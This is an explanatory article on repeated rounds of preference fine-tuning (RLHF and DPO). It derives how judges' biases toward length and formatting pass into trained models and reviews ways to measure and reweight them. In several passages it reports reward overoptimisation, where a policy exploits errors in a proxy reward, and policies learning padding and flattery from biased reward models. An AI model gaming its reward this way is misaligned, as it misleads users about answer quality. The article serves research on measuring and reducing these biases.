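# Repeated rounds of preference fine-tuning: do they remove spurious correlations or amplify them?

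## What is repeated when preference training runs in rounds?

A large language model assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from them. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text to teach it to continue a passage, then use supervised fine-tuning on example answers to teach it to respond to requests. Neither stage provides much information about which of two passable answers people would prefer. Preference fine-tuning adds that information. A judge picks one of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like the winner more probable and answers like the loser less probable.

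Developers often run preference training in several rounds. In each round, they sample answers from the model, collect comparisons of those answers and train the model on them. The newly trained model then supplies the answers for the next round. Judges have biases, such as a preference for long answers, and later rounds could either correct or reinforce the habits that these biases create. The outcome depends a good deal on what the developer repeats.

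### From a comparison to a trained model

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ an answer. The model being trained is called the *policy*. With weights $\theta$, it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The *judge*, which may be a person or another model, chooses between two answers. This produces a labelled pair, in which $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ is the loser.

Most methods assume that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Every answer has a score $r(x,y)$, called its reward, and only the difference between two scores matters:

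$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 0.5 higher than the other has a 62 per cent chance of winning, and one that scores 3 higher has a 95 per cent chance.

Nobody can observe $r$ directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore estimates it with a *reward model* $r_\phi$, often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its weights $\phi$ come from minimising

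$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of labelled pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The loss falls as winners' scores rise above losers' scores. It contains the label but no reason for the label, so any property that tends to accompany winning can help to lower it.

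The policy then trains against the learned score:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for departing from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy close to the kind of answer where the reward model is accurate, and it prevents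 the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward instead of the policy. The result is an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, plus a term in $Z(x)$ that cancels whenever two answers share a prompt. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

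$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The difference inside the brackets is the *implicit reward margin*. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, so it is much lighter to run. The standard alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), keeps four models in memory at once, according to the survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*.

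### Two rounds on a single prompt

This example uses the prompt "How do I stop my bicycle chain squeaking?" and a starting policy $\pi_0$ that has just finished supervised fine-tuning. All the numbers are illustrative.

The round begins with sampling two answers from $\pi_0$. One says in 30 words to wipe the chain, oil it and wipe off the excess. The other takes 90 words and lists the same three steps as bullet points, between an opening sentence on the value of maintenance and a closing offer of further help. Since both came from the current policy, they form a self-sampled pair. In the judging step, a rater compares them and picks the list. The prompt, the winner and the loser then go into the data set.

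Then DPO trains on this pair along with thousands of others. At the first step the policy and the reference are the same model, so both implicit rewards are zero and so is the margin between them. A zero margin corresponds to a 50 per cent chance that the rater picks the list, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Each step of training tends to raise the log-probability of the list and lower that of the short answer. Suppose that by the end the list's log-probability has risen by 2 and the short answer's has fallen by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$, which corresponds to a 62 per cent chance that the rater picks the list.

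What the model writes changes much more than that percentage suggests. The odds of producing the list instead of the short answer have grown by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. In general, when $\beta$ is small, a mild preference in the judge can become a strong one in the policy, because the exact solution divides the reward by $\beta$ before exponentiating it.

The first round produces $\pi_1$, and the second round repeats the same steps with answers sampled from $\pi_1$. Both answers about the bicycle chain are now likely to be bulleted lists, perhaps one of 90 words and one of 140. Such comparisons were rare in the first round, and the judge's label adds information that the old data lacked.

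The developer also has to decide what to do with the reference policy, and the exact solution shows how much can hang on this. Suppose that the rewards stay the same and that training reaches the optimum every time. If $\pi_0$ remains the reference, the second round poses the same problem as the first and changes nothing. If $\pi_1$ becomes the reference, the reward enters twice:

$$\pi_2(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}$$

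A single round with half the penalty would have produced the same policy. The factor of 148 becomes 148 squared, about 22,000. Actual training stops short of the optimum and uses a finite set of preference pairs, so neither case holds exactly, but updating the reference does let the policy move further from the original model.

Updating the reference model between rounds is common in current work. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to describe the internal features of neural networks in words, uses two rounds of DPO. In the first round, the supervised model supplies the preference pairs and serves as the reference. The model trained in that round fills both roles in the second.

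### Why developers repeat the round

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier policy wrote. Optimising the policy for high scores pushes it toward answers outside the reward model's training data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) identifies this mismatch as the problem that repeated rounds address. *Overoptimisation* occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

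In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so some of the apparent improvement was specific to that model. They attributed this to a shortage of data on high-scoring answers and proposed collecting more by having crowdworkers compare answers from the latest policy.

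A controlled test of two training runs, each with about 44,000 comparisons, supported the idea. One run used only the original data. The other drew equally from the original data, from answers that an early reward model had selected, and from policies trained in later rounds. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the advantage came from the source of the comparisons rather than their number.

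A reward model can go out of date within months. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Meta's social chat models and reports tests of each reward model on successive batches of human comparisons. The reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the human-preferred answer 72.5 per cent of the time on the September batch of static conversations, where annotators judge the last reply in a finished transcript. On the October, November and December batches, its accuracy was between 55.8 and 57.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A reward model whose training data ran through December reached 74.2 per cent on the December batch. Users and product features also changed over those months, so the shift in the policy's answers may not account for the whole drop.

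### From weekly updates to fifteen versions

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) updated their reward models and policies roughly every week, mixing new comparisons with old ones and training a new policy each time instead of continuing to train the last. Meta followed this pattern at a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, and more than a million human comparisons collected in weekly batches. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds, each with new human annotations. Some groups could not afford a permanent team of raters, so in *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) replaced human raters with a preference model trained on open data sets.

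Companies have continued to train in repeated rounds since then. The Ling Team at Ant Group reports in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) that it ran DPO in two phases, each with several iterations, then added a phase for formatting alone because it had found problems with the structure of answers during the process. Nie and colleagues give the fullest recent account. From January 2024 into 2025, their team produced 15 versions of a chat model, seven before the public launch and eight after it, for characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, the team gathers conversations with the deployed version, collects human comparisons, retrains the reward models on all the data so far and trains a new chat model. It starts each new model from Llama 3.1 and applies supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The target is engagement, meaning how many people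 use the characters and how much, which differs from answer quality.

### The choices that distinguish one procedure from another

All of these procedures repeat rounds of sampling, judging and training, but they differ in four ways that matter for whether an unwanted behavior can persist from one round to the next.

| Choice | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Human raters; a fixed reward model; a reward model retrained every round; the policy itself | Raters and a retrained reward model: Bai and colleagues, Nie and colleagues |
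| Which pairs count | The newest round only; all rounds together; a sample from each | All pairs for the reward model, the newest batches for DPO: *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Where training starts | The original model (reset); the last round's model (continued); a blend of the two | Reset: Bai and colleagues, Nie and colleagues |
| Which reference policy | The original model; the last round's model; an average of several | Last round's model: *SAEExplainer*. Moving average: Nie and colleagues |

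The judge matters most directly. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), one reward model with 13 billion parameters scores the answers in all three rounds, so any bias it has in the first round remains in the third. A retrained reward model can learn from fresh labels, but it will also learn any mistake the raters keep making. In some methods the policy grades its own answers, so the judge changes whenever the policy does. For mathematics and programming, developers can often check the final answer or run the code instead of using a preference judge, as Wang and colleagues explain, but most writing and advice can't be checked this way.

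Keeping old preference pairs preserves what earlier rounds taught, and adding new ones covers the answers the policy gives now. *Llama 2* reports that the model's third version, trained only on samples from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. The developers then brought back the best samples from all earlier versions. They say this dealt with the problem but give no figures.

Each round can either reset the model, discarding the previous round's weights, or continue training from those weights. After a reset, a habit from an earlier round can return only through the data or the judge. With continued training, it can also persist in the weights. Wolf and colleagues warn that undesirable behaviour from an early round may then be impossible to unlearn, and their experiments compare the two starting points.

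The reference policy can also be a compromise between the original model and the latest one. *TPMM-DPO* merges the current policy with earlier ones, using learned weights, and takes the merged model as the next reference. Nie and colleagues use a moving average of the initial and intermediate models. Both methods let the reference change, but more slowly than if the latest model replaced it.

### Features that accompany quality

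The two answers about the bicycle chain contained the same instructions but differed in length and layout, which the rater's choice rewarded. A *core feature* is a property that an answer's quality depends on, such as whether the instructions work. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the data but does not make the answer better. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) make the same division mathematically in *Selective Tie Learning*. They assume that preference depends only on core features, and that spurious features correlate with preference in the training data but may stop doing so once the model is in use.

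Length is the standard example. Longer answers often cover more ground, so length and quality go together in ordinary data, and a model can learn to write longer answers without covering more. Bullet lists are similar. Careful writers use them to set out steps, but putting wrong instructions in a list doesn't improve them. Nie and colleagues check for both by comparing how often such features occur in chosen and rejected answers. They also filter comparisons by the difference in length so that the reward model does not learn to score length itself.

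Neither feature is always spurious. The Ling Team tried a form of DPO that penalises length. It shortened answers, but ordinary DPO did better overall, particularly in mathematics and coding. The team guesses that this is because hard problems need long solutions. Length is spurious only when it exceeds what the content needs, and a word count alone can't measure that.

Moya and colleagues point out that the reliance on spurious correlations comes from the distribution of the training pairs, so more comparisons from that distribution leave it in place. A new round, however, draws its pairs from a new distribution, because the policy has changed. Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether this will reduce the reliance or amplify it.

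The hopeful view is that repeated rounds remove the habit. Once nearly every answer about the bicycle chain is a long bulleted list, the judge can no longer prefer an answer for having bullets and has to choose on other grounds, such as whether the advice is right. Raters also see many padded answers and can start marking them down, which gives a retrained reward model the examples it lacked. Bai and colleagues expected in 2022 that continued repetition would yield progressively better reward models and policies, though they meant quality in general, not style in particular.

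The pessimistic expectation is that repeated rounds amplify a spurious correlation. Given the same two lists, of 90 and 140 words, a judge that favors long answers will pick the longer one. The next policy then routinely writes 140 words, and the judge compares that with 200. Each round pushes the policy further in the same direction. If the reference policy is updated too, the penalty for moving away from it no longer counts the distance covered in earlier rounds.

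## How does one round make a model rely on style, and how is that measured?

The rater chose the 90-word list about the bicycle chain over the 30-word answer, but the label did not record whether the rater preferred its advice, its bullets or its closing offer of help. After training on thousands of such pairs, the policy prefers some mixture of these properties. For a simplified policy, we can derive exactly how the mixture depends on the pairs.

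### Splitting a comparison into content and style

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) describe each answer by a fixed list of numbers, its feature vector $\phi(x,y)$. One entry might be the number of correct steps and another the number of words. Their policy is *log-linear*, meaning that it gives each feature a weight and is more likely to produce answers with a higher weighted sum.

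$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

DPO uses only the difference between winner and loser, $\Delta\phi=\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)$. This difference has a core part $\Delta\phi_c$ and a spurious part $\Delta\phi_s$. If $\tilde\theta=\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the change in the weights relative to the reference policy, the implicit reward margin divides in the same way:

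$$\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi \;=\; \beta\,\tilde\theta_c^\top\Delta\phi_c \;+\; \beta\,\tilde\theta_s^\top\Delta\phi_s$$

The second term is the spurious reliance this round added. If $\tilde\theta_s$ is zero, the policy learned nothing about style from this round, though it may already have been biased toward long answers.

Real language models build their own features, and training can change those features as well as the weight the model gives them. *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, a post about the work on the LessWrong forum, suggests that light fine-tuning may mostly reweight features the model already represents. This is a conjecture, so the algebra is a guide to what can go wrong, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

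### Two routes to a preference for style

For a log-linear policy, DPO is logistic regression on feature differences. The gradient of its loss is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(m))\,\Delta\phi\big], \qquad m=\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$$

At the start of training, every margin $m$ is zero, so the factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is one half for every pair. The gradient is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$, where $\mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$ is the average difference between winners and losers. If winners are longer on average, the first step raises the weight on length. Moya and colleagues call this *mean spurious bias*.

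Later steps could in principle undo it. As margins grow, pairs that the policy already ranks correctly count for less. For small margins, $1-\sigma(m)$ is close to $\tfrac12-\tfrac{m}{4}$. The error in this straight-line approximation stays below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. Putting it into the gradient and looking for the point where the gradient vanishes gives

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu, \qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top\big]$$

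Each entry of the matrix $\Sigma$ is the average product of two feature differences. The entry for a core feature and a spurious feature is non-zero when style differences tend to accompany content differences. Inverting $\Sigma$ then divides the credit between features that vary together, so some of the credit for content goes to style. This second route, called *leakage*, operates even when winners and losers have the same average length.

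Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, give an example where the first route is hard to avoid. They wanted a model to recall facts from documents they had already trained it on. For each question, they used a reference answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer agreed with the reference on the facts, so the two differed mainly in wording and length. Ordinary DPO did not improve accuracy. Accuracy rose when they reversed the labels on the pairs whose answers agreed on the facts and weighted those pairs so that the average style difference cancelled. This change also stopped DPO from making correct answers less likely, so style may not explain the whole gain.

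Self-sampled pairs lack this built-in contrast because both answers come from the same policy. If the winner were chosen at random, winners and losers would not differ on average in any feature. Any average difference in length must therefore come from the judge's choices, either because the judge favors longer answers or because the better answers happen to be longer.

### A calculation with one feature of each kind

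The two routes can work against each other, which a small example makes visible. Take one core feature, how well the instructions work, and one spurious feature, surplus length. Choose the units so that each difference has an average square of 1, and let $\rho=0.4$ be the average product of the two differences. Winners lead by $\mu_c=0.5$ on content and by $\mu_s=0.3$ on length. All these numbers are illustrative. The solution is

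$$\tilde\theta_c=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_c-\rho\,\mu_s}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s-\rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

The length weight is $2/\beta$ times $(0.3-0.4\times0.5)/0.84$, which is about 0.12. If two answers follow instructions equally well but one is a unit longer, the margin is $2\times0.12=0.24$, which corresponds to a 56 per cent chance that the longer one is preferred. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds that the policy writes the longer answer rather than the shorter one grow by a factor of about 11.

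A developer who notices that winners are longer might drop or duplicate pairs until winners and losers have the same average length. This sets $\mu_s=0$, and if $\rho$ stays at 0.4, the length weight becomes about $-0.24$ times $2/\beta$. The policy then prefers the *shorter* of two equally good answers, by a wider margin than it preferred the longer one before.

| Average extra length of winners | Content weight ($\times\,2/\beta$) | Length weight ($\times\,2/\beta$) | Chance that the longer of two equally good answers wins |
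|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.24 | 38% |

The overshoot occurs because, in the small-margin approximation, DPO pushes every winner toward the same lead over its loser. With $\rho$ at 0.4 and equal average lengths, winners that are far better in content tend to be longer than their losers, while winners that are barely better tend to be shorter. Scoring on content alone would give the first group too large a lead and the second too small a lead, and a penalty on length evens them out.

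The middle row shows that winners should be longer than losers on average. Suppose a judge scores answers on content alone, with a weight of 1, and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula. For small score differences, the winners' average lead is half of $\Sigma$ times the judge's weights, or 0.5 on content and 0.2 on length. Winners are longer only because good answers tend to be longer, and DPO correctly gives length no weight. DPO also gives length no weight when score differences are larger, because its regression has the same form as the process that produced the labels.

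*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* proves that if either route is open, the spurious weight is "generically" non-zero, meaning for all but a vanishingly small set of possible averages. An unbiased Bradley-Terry judge produces averages inside that small set. The extra 0.1 of length in the first row therefore needs a separate explanation, and the simplest is that the judge favors length. A Bradley-Terry judge with a weight of 0.90 on content and 0.24 on length would produce exactly those averages, and DPO would reproduce that judge's preferences.

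A model can still come to rely on style when the judge is unbiased, for example if training stops early. The first step moves the weights in proportion to $\mu$, so in the middle row length at first gets 40 per cent as much weight as content, and only further training removes that weight. Real choices may also not follow the Bradley-Terry curve. Finally, word counts may be much easier for a model to detect than correct advice, a possibility that the fixed feature list leaves out.

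### Why more pairs of the same kind do not help

The spurious weight depends only on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which are both averages over the distribution that supplies the pairs. Ten times as many pairs from that distribution would give more precise estimates of these averages but wouldn't change the averages themselves. Moya and colleagues accordingly divide a model's performance shortfall in deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks as the data set grows, and a second part that depends on how conditions have shifted since training and not on the number of pairs.

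The second part does harm only when the shift is in the wrong direction. To a first approximation, if the core averages stay the same, the DPO objective changes by $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\tilde\theta_s^\top(\mu_s^{\text{use}}-\mu_s^{\text{train}})$. A preference for length does little harm as long as longer answers are better as often as they were in training. It becomes harmful when answers get longer without a matching increase in content, which preference training can itself cause.

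A test of the claim used a small neural network with artificial features, so that the link between style and quality could be reversed after training. A network that ignored style would have kept its accuracy after the reversal, but this one chose the better item about 25 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. According to the LessWrong post, accuracy stayed at that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

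In one test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, was trained with DPO to pick the better of two hotels from their descriptions. Which hotel was better depended on attributes such as price, distance and rating. Irrelevant details, such as building age, lobby size and number of employees, had a correlation of 0.99 with true value in the training data. After training, the model picked the better hotel in 92 per cent of new pairs of the same kind. Its accuracy fell to 74 per cent when the irrelevant details varied independently and to 64 per cent when their correlation was reversed.

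These results show that the mechanism also occurs in real networks, but they are a poor guide to how strong it is in ordinary preference data, where few stylistic features have a correlation with quality near 0.99. At that correlation, the denominator $1-\rho^2$ is about 0.02, so a slight imbalance in the averages produces a large weight.

### Pairs that differ only in style

Researchers can't read $\tilde\theta_s$ directly from a neural network, so they change an answer's style, keep its content the same, and check whether the model's preference changes. In the hotel test of *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues replaced seven irrelevant fields in a hotel's profile with those of another hotel. In another test, they took pairs of safe and unsafe answers, added different numbers of an emoji to each, and built style-only pairs by removing every emoji from the safe answer. They also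 train on style-only pairs with random labels to reduce the model's reliance on style.

For a set of $N$ such pairs held back from training, their summary measure is the *counterfactual energy*, the mean squared margin:

$$E_{\mathrm{cf}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n(\theta)^2$$

The energy is zero when the policy favours neither response in any pair. Squaring prevents a preference for longer responses on some prompts from cancelling a preference for shorter ones on others. In the calculation above, with length differences whose average square is 1, the energy is about 0.06 in the first row and 0.23 in the last, so by this measure equalising the average lengths roughly quadrupled reliance on length. Squaring also hides the direction of the change, so the average signed margin is worth reporting too.

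The implicit reward compares the policy with a reference policy. If the developer replaces the reference after every round, all the margins return to zero at the start of the next one, and the energy then measures only what the latest round has added. A policy could therefore strongly favor bullets and still have an energy near zero. Measuring every round against the original model avoids this. Margins also tend to grow as training continues, for content as well as style, so a rising energy alone does not show that style's influence has grown relative to content's.

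The pairs can be faulty, because an edit meant to change style may also change substance. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Rubrics on Trial* while testing grading criteria. In one example, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the criterion requires at least two separate steps of reasoning. A good answer factorises 21 and 27 and then shows that 29 is prime. An edit meant to break the criterion removed all the reasoning and left only "Answer: (C)". A judge rightly prefers the original, because the edited answer no longer justifies its choice.

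They solved this by adding a second comparison, in which a model first wrote the best answer it could without the feature. In this case, the answer was a single sentence noting that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. They then edited that answer to include the feature. The judge found the two versions equally good, so the two-step format was unnecessary. An equivalent test of length would both shorten long answers and lengthen short ones.

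If one language model writes all the edited versions, they also share its phrasing, and a preference for that phrasing can be mistaken for a preference about length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that reward models do score an answer higher or lower depending on how closely it resembles the writing of particular language models. *BiasReducer*, a method for correcting reward models (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), accounts for the shared phrasing by fitting a separate term for whatever all the rewrites have in common.

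### Length-controlled win rates

Style-only pairs test a preference between prepared answers, while other measures evaluate what the policy writes. The simplest is the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, picks the policy's answer over a fixed baseline model's. If the judge favors longer answers, a policy can raise its win rate by writing more.

Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction in 2024 for AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of this type. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's decisions. For policy $p$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, it has roughly this form:

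$$P(p \text{ beats } b\mid x)=\sigma\Big(a+c\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_p(x)-\ell_b(x)}{s}\Big)+d\,g_x\Big)$$

The term $a$ stands for the general difference between the two models. The middle term depends on the gap between the lengths $\ell_p$ and $\ell_b$ of their answers, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of such gaps. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so an answer that is 2,000 words longer gets hardly more credit than one that is 1,000 words longer. The last term accounts for prompts that are harder for one model than for the other. After fitting the coefficients, the evaluator sets the middle term to zero and averages the resulting predictions over all prompts. This average estimates how often the policy would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

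Suppose $a$ and $d$ are zero, $c$ is 0.8, and the policy's answers are longer by enough to make the $\tanh$ 0.5. The ordinary win rate is then $\sigma(0.4)$, about 60 per cent. The length-controlled rate is 50 per cent, so length accounts for the entire advantage.

That attribution may be wrong. Suppose the next policy adds a useful 40-word step to its bicycle advice, checking the chain for wear. Answers with this step are longer and win more often, but the regression doesn't measure usefulness, so it can attribute the gain to length and remove it. Fein and colleagues cite work arguing that length bias is not just a spurious correlation, because it partly reflects how much information an answer contains. The Ling Team's disappointing trial of a length penalty also suggests this.

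*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports similar growth in length when developers grade answers against a list of requirements instead of training a reward model on preferences. In one such system, requirements that an answer include something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and answers that met them tended to be longer than other answers to the same prompt. Some of the extra text would have been useful and some would have been padding, but the two can't be told apart by word count.

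Repeated rounds can also make the regression's length correction unreliable. The length coefficient comes from comparing prompts with different length gaps. If a late-round policy's responses are about 300 words longer than the baseline's on every prompt, the length term hardly varies, and the data can't separate the effect of length from the general difference $a$. The correction would then depend on how the evaluator constrains the fit.

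Finally, the correction adjusts only for length, so a judge that favors bullets or a confident tone still rewards them. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies confidence and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, as the features most likely to change with length when developers try to reduce length. A model's length-controlled win rate can therefore stay steady while the model relies more on some other aspect of style.

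### Comparison with a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimisation directly requires the true quality of every answer, but human ratings are slow to collect and contain errors. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran a simulation that instead used a large reward model, the *gold reward model*, as the standard of truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller *proxy* reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gap between the two scores measures how far the policy has exploited errors in the proxy. Wolf and colleagues use a gold model in their 2025 experiments on repeated rounds.

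The simulation gives researchers unlimited, consistent labels and a known objective for the policy, which are large advantages when studying ten rounds in a row. But the gold model is itself a trained reward model, so it can also be biased towards length. The proxy then learns the same bias from its labels, and both scores rise as the policy's answers get longer, even when the added text is padding.

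In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared reward models trained on two halves of the same data. This test has a related limit, because it can expose errors specific to one half but would miss a preference for long answers that raters show in both.

A commenter on the LessWrong post describes how this can mislead even when the second judge is much better than the first. Suppose a quick judge's scores correlate with true quality at 0.8, and a careful judge's at 0.95. Most of the careful judge's remaining errors may be ones the quick judge also makes, and neither score would reveal training that pushes the policy toward those shared errors. Researchers can reduce the risk by testing the gold model on style-only pairs before relying on it.

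### What current reward models do when style and quality conflict

Setting style against quality can also test the judge. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how RM-Bench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, does this. Each item begins with a better and a worse answer, both detailed and formatted with headings and lists. A language model rewrites each answer in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and one short. Pairing every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons.

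In three of the nine comparisons, the better answer also has the richer style, and these form the easy set. In another three, the styles match. In the last three, the hard set, the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted. A reward model that relies on content should do well on all three sets, while one that relies on style should do well on the easy set and badly on the hard one.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on the hard set. They also built a second test from 140,000 human votes collected by Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. It uses pairs in which style conflicts with the human preference. In both tests, a reward model is correct when it scores the preferred answer higher, and guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

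| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard set | Arena pairs where style conflicts with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 20.3% |

The average is 52.5 per cent on the hard set, barely better than guessing, and 33 per cent on the Arena pairs, so on those pairs the models usually gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected. Four of the five models date from 2024. The exception, the Skywork model, has the best score on the hard set and the second-worst on the Arena pairs, which suggests that doing well on one style test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

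The Arena figures probably overstate how much reward models rely on style. Votes are noisy, so selecting pairs where the vote went against style will include some where most people would have voted the other way. Even a perfect reward model would therefore score below 100 per cent. The hard set of RM-Bench is less affected because it does not select pairs based on votes.

Some newer reward models penalise long answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer averaging about 184 words, a correct answer averaging about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging about 477 words. A model without length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. For all five models, the difference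 between the two rates was statistically significant. An older model based on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model, favoured the padded version. Several of the newer models penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes scored the incorrect answer above the padded correct one.

Developers had trained those newer models on data curated to remove the preference for length. The overshoot resembles the last row of the calculation, though the experiment does not establish that leakage caused it. A fall in average length from one round to the next can therefore reflect a new bias as easily as the removal of the old one.

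Liu and colleagues also tested whether the reward model's bias carries over to the policy. They adjusted only the final layer of RM-Mistral-7B, which produces the score, to make it less sensitive to features such as length. They then trained two small language models against the original and the adjusted versions. The policies trained on the adjusted score produced less unnecessary text and less flattery, at about the same quality. The evaluator was Claude Sonnet 5, another language model, so its own biases may have affected the comparison. Still, the two runs differed only in the reward model's final layer, which is good evidence that a policy can learn a reward model's stylistic biases within a single round.

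## Why might repeating a reweighted round reduce reliance on style further?

A developer who suspects that a judge rewards length can keep the comparisons but give more weight in training to pairs in which the shorter answer won. One such correction usually leaves some reliance on style. Repeating it might reduce that reliance further because the developer can measure what is left and correct again.

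### What weights can change

Give pair $i$ a weight $\omega_i$ and write $m_i$ for its implicit reward margin. The weighted DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\omega(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_i\,\log\sigma(m_i)$$

A weight of 1 on every pair gives ordinary DPO. A weight of 0 removes a pair, and a weight of 2 has the same effect as including it twice. For a log-linear policy with small margins, the earlier solution keeps its form, but weighted averages replace the plain ones:

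$$\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma_\omega^{-1}\mu_\omega, \qquad \mu_\omega=\frac{\sum_i\omega_i\,\Delta\phi_i}{\sum_i\omega_i}, \qquad \Sigma_\omega=\frac{\sum_i\omega_i\,\Delta\phi_i\Delta\phi_i^\top}{\sum_i\omega_i}$$

Reweighting changes these averages, unlike adding more pairs from the same source. Developers can use the weights to balance pairs in which the longer answer won against pairs in which it lost, or to reduce the influence of labels that look unreliable. They can also keep only the pairs with a large implicit reward margin, which amounts to giving those pairs a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

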